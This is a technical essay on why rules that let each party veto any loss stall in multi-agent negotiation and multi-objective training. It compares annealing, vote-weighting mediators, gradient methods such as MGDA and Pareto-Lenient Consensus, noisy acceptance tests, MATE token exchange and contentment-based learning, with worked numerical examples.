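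The simplest agents, called hill-climbers, accept a change only if it raises their own payoff. When two of them negotiate, their behavior matches a unanimous acceptance rule except in how they treat ties, which random payoffs almost never produce. They soon get stuck. Suppose each of two clauses lowers both agents' payoffs by 0.5, but including both adds a further 1.6. Together the clauses raise each agent's payoff by 0.6, but adding either one first lowers it by 0.5, so both agents reject it. As with mutual defection, reaching the better outcome takes two changes, and the rule considers only one at a time.

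Conflict between the agents makes this worse. In a random contract, a flip helps each agent with probability 1/2, so about a quarter of all flips help both. (With ten independent agents, fewer than one in a thousand would help all of them.) The share shrinks as the contract gets better for either agent. Hill-climbers typically stopped making progress after about 100 proposals.

The veto seems to lower the total payoff more than the difficulty of the search does. According to the companion article, a single agent that always takes the best available flip gets about 97% of the payoff that a stronger search method finds. The total of two agents' payoffs is also a sum of pairwise influences, so the same simple search should do about as well on the total. Two hill-climbers with vetoes reach only 86% of the best total. When Klein and colleagues had hill-climbers vote for whatever raises the total,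 each ended up with a higher payoff of its own than a selfish hill-climber did. Voting that way requires comparable payoffs and requires each agent to trust the other to do the same.

### Refusing every loss is a way of defecting

The other kind of agent, the annealer, accepts some losses early on. Its name comes from simulated annealing, a search method that steps downhill now and then in order to reach a higher hill. If a proposal would reduce the agent's payoff by ΔU (a negative number if the payoff rises), the agent accepts it with probability

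P(accept) = min(1, e^(−ΔU/T)).

T is a "temperature" that falls during the negotiation. An annealer accepts a loss of 1 about 90% of the time when T is 10, 37% of the time when T is 1, and practically never when T is 0.1, so by then it behaves like a hill-climber. *Negotiating Complex Contracts* misprints the formula with max in place of min, which would make the agent accept everything, but the companion article prints it correctly.

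In the table below, the pair of numbers gives each agent's payoff as a fraction of the best it could get from any contract, with Agent 1 first. The number in brackets is the total payoff as a fraction of the best possible total.

| | Agent 2 refuses losses | Agent 2 anneals |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 refuses losses** | 0.73 / 0.74 (0.86) | 0.99 / 0.51 (0.86) |
| **Agent 1 anneals** | 0.51 / 0.99 (0.86) | 0.84 / 0.84 (0.98) |

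Two annealers do much better than two hill-climbers, and 0.84 is close to the highest score an even split allows, because the agents' best contracts differ. But when an annealer is paired with a hill-climber, it keeps accepting losses while its partner accepts none, so the contract drifts to one that is nearly perfect for the hill-climber. Since the two tables of influences are independent, that contract is little better for the annealer than one picked at random.

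Keeping only changes that both agents accept was meant to stop exploitation, but it moves the prisoner's dilemma from the contract to the voting, where annealing is cooperation and refusing losses is defection. Against an annealer, an agent gets 0.99 by refusing losses and 0.84 by annealing. Against a hill-climber, which refuses losses, it gets about 0.73 by refusing and 0.51 by annealing. Refusing is better in both cases, so two self-interested agents both refuse and get about 0.73 each, when they could have had 0.84 by annealing.

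Klein and colleagues tried two fixes without changing the mediator. One was to start the annealer at a low temperature. With a starting temperature of 3, it no longer lost out to hill-climbers, but the total payoff was only slightly better than with two hill-climbers.

The other was a tit-for-tat voter, which starts as an annealer and turns into a hill-climber if its partner proves to be one. It can tell from how often the partner accepts, but the difference becomes clear only after several hundred proposals, and 40 to 60% of the final total is already settled in the first 100. For this experiment the researchers give payoffs as plain totals. Two hill-climbers get 400 each and two annealers 550. A hill-climber gets 700 against an annealer, which gets 180, and 500 against a tit-for-tat voter, which gets 340. (Hill-climbers' payoffs are 27% below annealers' here, but only about 13% below in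 the table above, so the fractions apparently count from a different zero.)

Klein and colleagues call this result inconclusive because hill-climbing is still the best reply to an annealer. Their numbers can be read more hopefully, since two tit-for-tat voters get 550 each and either would get only 500 by switching to hill-climbing. However, two hill-climbers are also in equilibrium. If every partner is either a tit-for-tat voter or a hill-climber, starting as an annealer is better only when the chance of meeting another tit-for-tat voter is above 55%.

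How much negotiators gain by annealing rather than hill-climbing depends on the problem. Marsa-Maestre, Gimenez-Guzman and colleagues used the same procedure in *Nonlinear negotiation approaches for complex-network optimization* (2019) to let two network providers settle which of 11 radio channels each Wi-Fi access point should use. Their hill-climbers accepted ties, so a change that helped one provider and didn't affect the other could pass. With 15 access points and 15 client devices in random positions, pairs of hill-climbers and pairs of annealers did about equally well, with totals of 15.88 and 15.86. With 100 access points and 500 devices, hill-climbers reached 188.13 and annealers 208.23, or 11% more. The study doesn't report what happens when an annealer meets a hill-climber, so it shows how much stalling lowers the total but not how much a negotiator could gain by letting the other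 side make the concessions.

### Letting the mediator take the risk

The successful fix moved the annealing into the mediator and left agents free to refuse every loss. The mediator built on contracts that one or both agents had rejected, often at the start and hardly ever at the end. When agents could only vote yes or no, total payoffs stayed well below those of two annealing agents, because the mediator could not tell a small loss from a large one.

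Klein and colleagues therefore had agents mark each vote as strong or weak. A strong acceptance counts 1, a weak acceptance 0, a weak rejection −1 and a strong rejection −2. The mediator adds the two numbers and accepts the proposal if the sum is at least 0. Two acceptances always pass. A strong acceptance also passes against a weak rejection, so the mediator overrides the agent that objected. A weak acceptance against a weak rejection adds up to −1 and fails, as does a strong acceptance against a strong rejection. The mediator may still follow up a failed proposal by chance. The total rose to about 99% of the best possible, and finer grades of strength brought no further gain.

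This rule no longer requires unanimous acceptance, so a contract can go through over one agent's objection. Both agents gain on average, with 0.84 each instead of about 0.73, but neither is guaranteed to do at least as well as under the original contract. A designer could restore that guarantee by holding a final vote and returning to the original contract if either agent prefers it. Each agent could then veto the result of the whole search but not the individual steps. However, an agent that benefits from an unfair original contract could again block a fairer one.

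Marked votes give agents a new incentive to call every vote strong. An agent that does this can push through changes that bring it only a small gain and block overrides that would cause it only a small loss. The next table shows what truthful and exaggerating agents got, first with the mediator just described and then with a version that limits overrides. Totals are again in brackets.

| | No limit on overrides | Lead in overrides limited to 3 |
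|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 0.84 / 0.84 (0.99) | 0.84 / 0.84 (0.98) |
| One exaggerates (its payoff first) | 0.93 / 0.66 (0.93) | 0.78 / 0.81 (0.92) |
| Both exaggerate | 0.81 / 0.81 (0.92) | 0.79 / 0.79 (0.91) |

Without the limit, a negotiator who exaggerates gets 0.93 instead of 0.84 against a truthful partner, and 0.81 instead of 0.66 against an exaggerator. This makes the choice between honesty and exaggeration the third prisoner's dilemma so far.

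The rule that worked was that neither agent could be more than three overrides ahead of the other at any point in the negotiation. Requiring equal numbers of overrides over the whole negotiation wasn't enough. Rationing strong votes didn't help either, because a small ration deprived the mediator of information it needed, while a large one let an exaggerator save its strong votes for the end and then shift the contract in its favor.

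This limit makes overrides scarce, and an exaggerator wastes some of them on small gains. Suppose an override brings an agent a gain of either 1 or 3. A truthful agent votes strongly only for the 3s, so it uses nearly all its overrides on them. An exaggerator uses its overrides on both kinds and averages perhaps 2. Since both agents get about the same number of overrides, the truthful one gains more. In the simulations, a truthful agent scored 0.84 and an exaggerator 0.78 when the partner was truthful. When the partner exaggerated, they scored 0.81 and 0.79.

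The last of these margins is narrow, though Klein and colleagues report that truthful agents' advantage was statistically significant. They found the same pattern for agents that exaggerated always, at random, or only near the end. They have no proof that it holds for every way of misreporting, and a learning agent would try ways that they did not test.

The mediator could also favour one side, since it can ignore votes, so the companion article describes a version without one. The agents take turns proposing a flip, and dice that both can see decide whether a rejected proposal goes through. Each agent starts with two tokens. An agent that wins an override gives a token to the agent it overrode, and an agent with no tokens can't override. The tokens compensate the overridden agent with influence, instead of the binding payments used in some contracts between language-model agents. This version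 also reached about 99% of the best total. It took about 200 proposals, compared with 2,500 with the mediator, probably because each agent proposed changes it wanted instead of random ones.

### What a strong vote compares

A hill-climber's vote requires no common scale, because the agent only has to know which of two contracts it prefers. Strong and weak votes also seem to require no common scale. Klein and colleagues set each agent's thresholds so that about half of its acceptances and half of its rejections were strong. An agent's votes therefore depend on how a gain compares with its other gains, so multiplying all its payoffs by ten would not change its votes.

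But the mediator compares one agent's gains with the other's losses when it lets a strong acceptance outweigh a weak rejection. In effect, this rule assumes that a gain in the upper half of one agent's gains is larger than a loss in the lower half of the other's losses. The assumption was sound in these simulations because both agents' influences came from the same range of random numbers. If the contract decided whether one party stayed in business and only slightly changed the other's costs, however, both parties would still cast equal shares of strong votes, and the mediator would treat their stakes as equal.

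Whether that is a fault depends on whether the payoffs are comparable. If they are, the votes discard information and the mediator will sometimes accept changes that lower the total. If they aren't, no true total exists, and giving both parties the same share of strong votes is a convention that a designer has to defend as fair. The limit on overrides is a similar convention, since it equalises their number but not their size. Annealing agents have a different problem. An agent's temperature is in the same unit as its payoffs, so if two agents follow the same temperature schedule, the one with the larger numbers concedes less.

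None of these simulations included errors in measuring gains. Each agent knew exactly what a contract was worth to it.

### The same stall in gradient training

A training method can apply the same veto to the small adjustments it makes to the many numbers in a neural network. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, showed how to find a small step that improves several objectives at once whenever one exists. *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021) describes this family of methods as allowing no objective to get worse from one step to the next.

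An objective's gradient lists how fast the objective rises as each adjustable number increases. Multiple-gradient descent takes a weighted average of the objectives' gradients, with weights that are at least 0 and sum to 1, and picks the weights that make the average as short as possible. A small enough step in the direction of this average improves every objective, unless its length is zero. In that case, no small step improves them all, and training stops.

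The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this, provided that one trainer controls both policies. As before, Row cooperates with probability x and Column with probability y, and Row's payoff is 1 − x + 4y − xy. At mutual defection, Row's payoff changes at rates −1 and 4 as x and y rise, and Column's at rates 4 and −1. The shortest weighted average of (−1, 4) and (4, −1) gives each a weight of one half and equals (1.5, 1.5). Both probabilities therefore rise together until both players always cooperate. If each player instead followed the gradient of its own payoff from the same point, both would keep defecting.

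If Row starts out exploiting Column, with x = 0 and y = 1, the only possible changes are for Row to cooperate more or Column to cooperate less. Either change lowers Row's payoff, so a method that always applies the veto stays at this starting point.

Rescaling one payoff does not affect whether a step raises every payoff, but it can change which of the steps that do so is chosen. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) equivalently defines the MGDA direction as the one that maximizes the smallest gain among the objectives, with a penalty on the length of the step. Finding the smallest gain requires comparing gains across objectives.

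Suppose we write Row's payoffs in a unit one tenth as large, so that its numbers are ten times bigger. Row's gradient at mutual defection becomes (−10, 40), and the shortest average becomes about (3.3, 1.1). Row's cooperation rises three times as fast as Column's. In the limit of small steps, both payoffs gain equally in the numbers used in training, so Row gains a tenth as much as Column in the original unit. Training stops when Row always cooperates and Column cooperates 44% of the time. Row then gets 1.31 and Column 4.13, whereas each got 3 with the original unit, so Column gets most of the gain only because of an arbitrary choice of unit. Both results improve on mutual defection for both players, and a unanimous acceptance rule would allow either.

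Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, prove that multiple-gradient descent improves all objectives at equal rates. They treat this as a defect because an objective that is nearly finished holds back the rest, so they divide each gradient by its length before averaging. This also removes the dependence on units, since multiplying a payoff by ten no longer changes its normalized gradient. They also tested dividing by the square of the length, which brings the dependence back in the opposite direction, so the player with the larger numbers would gain more.

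They trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, to be both helpful and harmless, and averaged the two scores, which also assumes that the scores share a common scale. On one dataset, the average was 6.64 with plain multiple-gradient descent, 7.70 with each gradient divided by its length, and 7.24 with each divided by the square of its length. On another dataset, the averages were 9.56, 11.19 and 11.23, respectively.

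Rescaling doesn't remove the stall. A point from which no small step improves every objective is called Pareto-stationary. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto-stationary, at least when the adjustable numbers are unconstrained, but the reverse need not hold. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) notes that with non-convex objectives, which neural networks usually have, training can stop at a point that isn't Pareto-optimal. A better outcome for every objective may lie farther away, as it did for the hill-climbers with their 100 clauses. Even when the method reaches a Pareto-optimal point, the designer has no control over which one, according to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021). Trainers also have only noisy estimates of the gradients, so a step that seems to improve every objective may not.

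Désidéri's earlier report, *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)*, treats improving all objectives together as a "cooperative" phase. When that phase ends, the designer can stop or go on to a competitive phase, in which each objective is assigned part of the design and improving one may worsen another.

### Allowing some objectives to lose for a while

In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) relax the veto during training, much as annealing does in a negotiation. They describe their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, as a game whose players are objectives of a single language model, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. These objectives can't exaggerate or refuse to concede, so the method doesn't have the incentive problems that Klein and colleagues studied.

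For each token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces, training estimates an advantage for every objective, meaning how much better or worse than expected that choice was. Ordinary training with a weighted sum makes the token more likely if the weighted advantages add up to more than zero. Pareto-Lenient Consensus first shrinks some of the negative ones. If an objective loses while the others have a combined gain of S, the method multiplies the loss by

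2/(1 + e^(S/τ)),

where τ sets how sharply leniency responds to the gain. The factor is 1 when S is zero and approaches 0 as S grows.

Suppose two objectives have equal weights, τ is 0.5, and a token has an advantage of 1 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness. The plain weighted sum is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training would make the token less likely. The factor for S = 1 is about 0.24, which shrinks the harmlessness term from −1 to −0.24. The sum becomes 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26, so training makes the token more likely. The factor depends only on how much the other objectives gain, not on how much this one loses. In this example, the token would still become more likely if the loss were up to four times the gain. Klein and colleagues' mediator was stricter, since a strong rejection from one negotiator defeated a proposal that the other strongly accepted, unless chance revived it.

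Leniency also depends on units, because S adds advantages from different reward models. Unless the trainer normalises these advantages, an objective measured on a larger scale allows larger losses on the others.

Tan and colleagues prove that the leniency fades and training settles if advantages shrink towards zero near the end. They acknowledge that leniency may stay active for much longer in highly random settings. This is to be expected, because random errors that make S positive shrink the penalty for a loss, but errors that make S negative don't enlarge it. The errors therefore don't cancel out, and noise makes the method more lenient on average than the true advantages would justify.

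The noise experiment doesn't settle how much this matters. The researchers corrupted 30% of each training batch by subtracting a random penalty from the rewards. Scores fell, but Pareto-Lenient Consensus still scored higher than the same method without leniency. Because the corruption only lowered rewards, the experiment tested the effect of a bias. Payoff noise that averages to zero might have a different effect.

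With clean rewards, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to be helpful and harmless, and had another language model grade its answers from 0 to 10. Pareto-Lenient Consensus averaged 7.49, and Li and colleagues' rescaled multiple-gradient method averaged 7.03. Individual grades had a standard deviation of about 2.5, which doesn't include variation between training runs. A model trained on only one of the two rewards averaged 7.13, so the multiple-gradient method was not a strong baseline here. The researchers then added humour as a third objective and measured the volume of score combinations that each method's solutions match or beat. This was about 19.2 for Pareto-Lenient Consensus and 14.2 for the multiple-gradient method. Changing an objective's unit would multiply both volumes by the same amount, so this comparison, unlike the averages, doesn't require the objectives to share a scale.

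The results were sensitive to τ. In a test with humour and helpfulness, the two scores totalled 2.72 at a τ of 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1. The paper lists 0.5 as its setting, the worst of the five values in that test. In one odd sample answer, the model is asked whether to skip paying a ticket. It says yes and calls ticket costs unfair taxation, then recommends paying all fees that the law requires. Tan and colleagues present this as a good balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

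If the objectives were the payoffs of separate agents, leniency could also let a group with large enough gains impose losses on the same agent step after step, because the method has no equivalent of the limit of three overrides.

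## Accepting a change when each party's gain is measured with noise

Unlike the simulated negotiators, a party whose payoffs vary from one episode to the next can only estimate what a change is worth, and a unanimous acceptance rule has to rely on those estimates. Suppose each party compares its average payoff over N episodes before a change with its average over N episodes after it. If its payoff in a single episode has standard deviation σ, the error in its estimated gain has standard deviation

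s = σ√(2/N).

In the earlier example with payoffs of 1 or 5, σ is 2, and s is about 0.28 for 100 episodes on each side. With that many episodes, the error is close to normally distributed. We'll assume for now that the parties' errors are independent and that the rule keeps a change when every estimated gain is at least zero.

### What gets through

A party that truly gains s has an 84% chance of seeing a gain. The probability that two such parties both see a gain is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.71, and this probability falls further as the group grows. The table gives the probability that the rule keeps a change.

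| True effect of the change | 2 parties | 5 parties | 10 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains s | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Nobody gains or loses | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| One party loses s, all others gain 3s | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Adding parties makes good changes less likely to pass but does little to protect a single party who would lose, because only that party's own test is likely to block the change. In a group of ten, a change that raises everyone's payoff by s is barely more likely to pass than one that lowers one member's payoff by s and raises everyone else's by 3s.

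A 16% error rate does more damage when a search tries many changes. Suppose a search proposes 1,000 changes to two parties. Fifty of them raise both parties' payoffs by s, and the other 950 raise one party's payoff by 3s and lower the other's by s. The rule accepts about 35 of the good changes and 150 of the harmful ones, so about four out of five accepted changes hurt one party. Resubmitting has the same effect, because a harmful change tested ten times on new episodes has an 82% chance of being accepted at least once.

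Accepted changes also look better than they are. A change that has no real effect on payoffs is accepted only if the errors favour every party, and each party's estimated gain then averages 0.8s. When a change that lowers a party's payoff by s is accepted, that party's estimated gain averages about 0.5s.

This matters most when a trainer saves episodes by storing the average measured for the accepted behaviour and comparing the next proposal with it. After a worthless change passes, the stored average is about 0.4s too high, which is half the apparent gain. The other half arose because noise made the old behaviour look worse than it was. Each further worthless change must beat the stored average to pass, so each one that passes raises it further. Once the average is too high by s for each of two parties, a change truly worth s to each looks worthless and passes with probability 0.25 instead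 of 0.71. With ten parties, it passes less than once in a thousand times.

Noise also alters whose objections count. When true gains are small compared with the errors, the probability that two parties both accept is approximately

1/4 + 0.2(g₁/s₁ + g₂/s₂),

where g₁ and g₂ are the true gains and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of the errors. The rule then favours changes that raise the sum of the gains, with each gain divided by that party's own noise. A party with noisy payoffs has a weak veto. If s is 0.1 for Row and 1 for Column, a change that moves 0.1 from Column to Row passes 39% of the time, and the reverse change passes 9% of the time. Multiplying Column's payoffs by ten would change neither figure, because its gain and its noise would grow together. The rule therefore remains scale-invariant, but it doesn't treat the parties equally.

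The errors may not be independent, since the parties often take part in the same episodes. If every party's error were always the same, a change worth s to each would pass 84% of the time, regardless of the group's size. The change with one victim would still pass 16% of the time.

### How many episodes each remedy needs

The most direct remedy is to observe more episodes. The next table shows how many episodes each side of the comparison needs, when σ is 2, for a change that gains every party 0.1 to pass 90% of the time. The last column applies a strict margin, under which a party accepts only if its estimated gain is at least 1.645s. A party that doesn't truly gain then accepts at most 5% of the time.

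| Parties | Estimated gain of at least 0 | Estimated gain of at least 1.645s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,100 | 8,600 |
| 5 | 3,300 | 10,800 |
| 10 | 4,300 | 12,500 |

These figures come from N = 2σ²(k + z)²/g², where g is the true gain and k is the margin in units of s. We choose z so that all parties' tests succeed together 90% of the time, which gives 1.63, 2.04 or 2.31 for two, five or ten parties. Without a margin, going from two parties to ten only doubles the number of episodes needed. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples it.

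If the number of episodes stays fixed, a strict margin rejects more of the changes that benefit everyone. When two parties would each gain s, it lowers the chance of acceptance from 71% to 7%. It also lowers the chance of accepting the change that gives one party 3s and leaves the other worse off by s, from 16% to 0.4%. The 5% limit holds for any number of parties, because a harmful change has to pass the test of the party it harms, but it doesn't hold across many proposals. To keep the chance of accepting any harmful change below 5% over 100 proposals, the margin has to rise to 3.29s, and two parties then need about 19,400 episodes on each side.

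Shared random seeds can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. A seed fixes the random draws in a simulation, so the trainer can test the old and new behaviour under the same draws and compare the payoffs pair by pair. If the paired payoffs have a correlation of 0.9, the error variance falls by 90%, and 210 episodes give the same precision as 2,100 with independent draws. The correlation may disappear, though, if the new behaviour changes the order in which the simulation uses its draws. Each proposed change also needs new seeds, or the trainer will accept changes that happen to suit one set of draws.

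The average that led the trainer to accept a change tends to be too high, so the trainer measures the new behaviour again on new episodes and stores that result as the new status quo, even if it is lower. Averaging the two results would leave half of the bias in place.

The trainer can instead require a change to pass a second test on new episodes. For two parties, this lowers the chance of accepting the harmful change from 16% to 2.5%, but also lowers the chance of accepting the change worth s to each from 71% to 50%. A single test with twice as many episodes would accept the good change 85% of the time and the harmful one 8% of the time. The better choice depends on how many proposals are harmful. The second test adds few episodes when most proposals fail the first, since only those that pass need it.

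### How small losses add up

A lenient margin accepts a change if no party's estimated loss exceeds a set limit. With a limit of s, a change that gives every party s passes 95% of the time with two parties and 79% with ten. But the change that gives one party 3s and leaves the other s worse off now passes half the time.

Leniency is dangerous when changes can be repeated, even without noise. Suppose Row and Column start out always cooperating, and each accepts any change that lowers its payoff by at most 0.05. Row proposes to cooperate one percentage point less often. This raises Row's payoff by 0.02 and lowers Column's by 0.03, so both accept. If the new behaviour then becomes the status quo, Row can make the same proposal again. After 100 such changes, Row always defects, Column still always cooperates, and Column's payoff has fallen from 3 to 0 in steps of 0.03.

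A designer can prevent this by also comparing every proposal with a fixed reference, so that losses since that point can never add up to more than the margin. If the reference is mutual cooperation, Column's payoff can't fall below 2.95, but if it is mutual defection, Row can still take nearly everything Column gained from cooperating.

When measurement errors are large, a margin of zero also lets the rule accept changes that cause small losses. If both payoffs are as noisy as in the earlier example and each test uses 100 episodes per side, Row's proposal to cooperate slightly less passes 24.2% of the time, and the opposite proposal passes 25.6% of the time. If the search proposes both equally often, the errors roughly cancel. But if Row makes all the proposals and always proposes to cooperate less, the rule slows its progress by a factor of about four without stopping it.

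### What each party's average has to mean

These tests don't require a common scale, but each party's average payoff must be meaningful. Suppose a change replaces a guaranteed payoff of 4 with an even chance of 0 or 10. The average rises from 4 to 5, so the party accepts. If we record the same payoffs as square roots, the guaranteed payoff becomes 2 and the gamble becomes an even chance of 0 or 3.16, which averages 1.58. The party now rejects the change, although both scales rank the three outcomes in the same order.

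Running more episodes can't show which answer is right, because the two records would give different answers even if the true averages were known. The designer has to decide whether going from 4 to 10 is worth more to that party than going from 0 to 4. Transformations that compress large payoffs make the party more averse to risk and can reverse its vote.

### MATE: a local test that moves tokens

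A designer can also let agents continually check their own situations and adjust their rewards based on the results. Phan, Sommer and colleagues describe one such method, MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. After every move, the agents go through four steps.

1. Each agent checks whether its situation has improved. It adds its latest payoff to the discounted value it expects from the new situation and subtracts the value it expected from the old one.
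2. If the result is at least zero, the agent sends a token worth x to every neighbour.
3. An agent that receives a token repeats the check with x added to its own payoff. It answers with +x if the result is at least zero and with −x otherwise.
4. Each agent trains on its payoff plus the largest token it received plus the lowest answer to its own tokens.

No agent can block a change, but one that gains at a neighbour's expense has to give up some of its reward. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect on the prisoner's dilemma. With an incentive of size x, two cooperators each get 3 + 2x, an exploiter gets 5 − x, its victim gets x, and two defectors get 1 each. Once x is at least 1, cooperating is at least as good as defecting, whichever move the other agent makes. When x is exactly 1, an agent facing a cooperator gets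 5 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, and an agent facing a defector gets 1 either way.

Phan and colleagues tested MATE in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Coin and Harvest, with 20 training runs per experiment. In Coin, agents collect coloured coins on a grid and gain 1 for each, but when an agent takes a coin of another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. In Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and they can briefly disable one another. With a token of 1, MATE matched the best methods in the prisoner's dilemma and had the highest total payoff in Coin with two and four agents and in Harvest with twelve.

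The outcome depended on the choice of test. A simpler version checked only whether the latest payoff was at least the agent's average so far, ignoring what the new situation might be worth, and it led to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

The researchers also had one agent break the protocol by leaving it completely, by sending no tokens, or by ignoring the answers to its tokens. In Coin with four agents, each kind of defection lowered the total payoff. Leaving completely lowered it most, but even then the group did better than naive learners. In Harvest with twelve agents, one defector made no noticeable difference. These results are for whole groups, so they don't show whether the defector benefited.

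Lost messages had a similar pattern. Sending and receiving could each fail with the same probability. In Coin with four agents, cooperation dropped at a failure rate of 10%, when about two-thirds of token-and-answer exchanges would succeed. In Harvest, cooperation held up to a failure rate of 40%, when only 13% of exchanges would succeed, and dropped at 80%. Local failures may spread less in Harvest because its agents exchange tokens only with agents they can see, while agents in Coin exchange them with everyone.

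The algorithm could add to the damage because an agent that has sent tokens starts by counting the answer as +1 and lowers that value only when a worse answer arrives. A missing answer therefore counts as acceptance, and an exploiter benefits when its victim's refusal is lost. Under a unanimous acceptance rule, a missing vote can count as a rejection instead.

The check in the first step is scale-invariant, but the tokens are not, because every agent adds the same x to its own payoff. If Row's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were ten times larger and the token were still 1, Row would get 32 from mutual cooperation and 49 from exploiting Column. A much larger token doesn't reliably fix this. In Coin with four agents, tokens above 1 often let one agent bribe the others to stay away while it collected the coins alone.

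In *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024), agents derive a token from their own value estimates and agree on the average. In a version of Coin with smaller payoffs, 97% of the coins agents collected were of their own colour, compared with 69% for MATE with a fixed token and 50% for naive learners. Cooperation fell when two agents used tokens of different sizes, even if each size worked well when both used it. The method assumes that all agents have similar value estimates, so it adapts when everyone's payoffs change scale together but not when agents' payoffs are on different scales to begin with.

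When the 2026 study rescaled all payoffs during training, MATE lost much of its cooperation in every case but one, while the proposed replacement, DRIVE, kept cooperating. DRIVE's agents adjust their rewards by the difference between one agent's payoff and a neighbour's average, so it requires comparable payoffs even more directly than MATE does. The proof that rescaling does no harm applies only when the rescaling is the same for all agents. DRIVE also relies on honest messages, since a false answer can impose an undeserved penalty.

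### Learning from contentment

Agents can find joint actions with a high total payoff without seeing one another's payoffs. *Achieving Pareto optimality through distributed learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2014) shows how, and *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) restates the method. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Each agent remembers a baseline action and the payoff it brought, and is either content or discontent.

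A content agent almost always repeats its baseline action, and it remains content if its payoff stays the same. If the payoff changes, or if the agent tries another action, its latest action and payoff become its baseline. It then stays content with probability ε^(1 − u), where u is the latest payoff and ε is a small number, and otherwise becomes discontent. A discontent agent picks actions at random, and after each one it becomes content with the probability given by the same formula.

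High payoffs therefore make contentment more likely. If all n agents are discontent, the probability that they become content together is the product of their separate probabilities,

ε^(1 − u₁) × … × ε^(1 − uₙ) = ε^(n − W),

where W is the total of their payoffs. Multiplying probabilities adds the payoffs in the exponent, much as the noisy votes of two parties added up their gains. Take a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.5 each for mutual cooperation, 0.2 each for mutual defection, and 0.8 and 0 when one player exploits the other. With ε at 0.01, two discontent players who try mutual cooperation both become content 1% of the time. For exploitation the figure is 0.4%, and for mutual defection it is 0.06%. As ε approaches zero, these ratios grow without limit, and the agents spend nearly all their time at joint actions with the highest total payoff.

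This guarantee requires that any group of agents can always affect those outside it, so that discontent agents can unsettle content ones. The method also requires comparable payoffs, because it maximises their sum. The outcome is Pareto-optimal but may leave an agent worse off than it was at the start.

Shah and Marden show that the method can fail when a player doesn't follow it. If one player in this prisoner's dilemma always cooperates, the other learns to exploit it. If one agent acts at random, the rest never settle. A self-interested agent can also do better by running the method on distorted payoffs. If Row treats 0.8 as 0.9 and 0.5 as 0.02, the total appears to be 0.9 when Row exploits Column and only 0.52 when both cooperate, so the players end up with Row exploiting Column. The same distortion defeats any method that always maximises the total and lets each agent use only its own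 actions and payoffs. It resembles the exaggerated votes in the contract negotiations, but here there is no mediator to limit it.

Random disturbances create a different problem, because they can change a payoff when no agent has changed its action. *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (Ramesh, Schmitt and Lygeros, 2016) lets content agents ignore any payoff within a margin of their baseline. The margin is the largest difference that disturbances can make to any agent's payoff for a fixed joint action. When a content agent ignores a change, it also keeps its old baseline, so small losses can't accumulate past the margin as they did for Column.

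But the baseline is a single payoff, not an average, and lucky payoffs make agents content more often, so learning can end in a status quo that looks better than it is. The study's theorem is that, in the long run, the agents settle on the joint action with the highest total payoff under its most favourable disturbance. If one joint action always has a total of 1 and another has 1.2 or 0.4 with equal chance, they settle on the second, although it averages only 0.8. They would do so even if the 1.2 were very rare.

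### One bit per agent

Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-Bit Feedback*, replace moods with a one-bit message. For a set number of rounds, every agent acts at random. After each round, an agent sends a 0 if its payoff isn't above a threshold. If it is, the agent sends a 1 with probability ε^(1 − wu), where w is a weight for that agent, and a 0 otherwise. Whenever all agents send a 1, each adds one to its count for the action it just played. At the end, each agent commits to the action with the highest count.

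The probability that everyone sends a 1 again depends on the total payoff, so the best joint action collects the most counts. Regret is the total payoff lost compared with playing the best joint action from the start. If there is a single best joint action and ε is small enough, expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Unlike the guarantee for moods, this bound holds for a finite number of rounds and doesn't require the agents to affect one another. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) bounds expected regret when agents exchange signals of contentment over a changing network.

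The logarithm comes with a constant that can be enormous. The proof requires ε to be less than M^(−1/Δ), where M is the number of joint actions that meet every threshold and Δ is the gap between the best and second-best total payoffs. With ten agents, two actions each and a gap of 0.1, ε would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰. If the best total were 7, the agents would all send a 1 about once in 10⁹⁰ tries. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers found that larger values of ε work in games with larger gaps.

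In their simulation with ten agents, the method found the best joint action when ε was suitable and exploration lasted long enough. In the same game, the method of Marden, Young and Pao spent almost no time at the best joint action over 10¹⁰ steps, and its total payoff averaged about 11% below the best.

The thresholds work as a veto, and they can speed up learning. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the gap between mutual cooperation and exploitation is 0.2. If all four outcomes count, ε has to be below about 0.001, and the players jointly endorse mutual cooperation about once in 4,100 rounds. If each player sets a threshold of 0.1, neither ever endorses being exploited. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain, and the gap between them is 0.6. ε can then be as high as 0.3, and the players endorse mutual cooperation about once in 13 rounds.

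Kiremitci and colleagues assume exact payoffs, and noise would again favour lucky draws. With ε at 0.01, an agent whose payoff is always 0.5 sends a 1 in 10% of rounds. An agent whose payoff is 0.2 or 0.7 with equal chance sends a 1 in about 14% of rounds, even though its average payoff is lower, at 0.45. Averaging the payoff over several rounds of the same joint action before sending the bit would reduce this bias but take more rounds.

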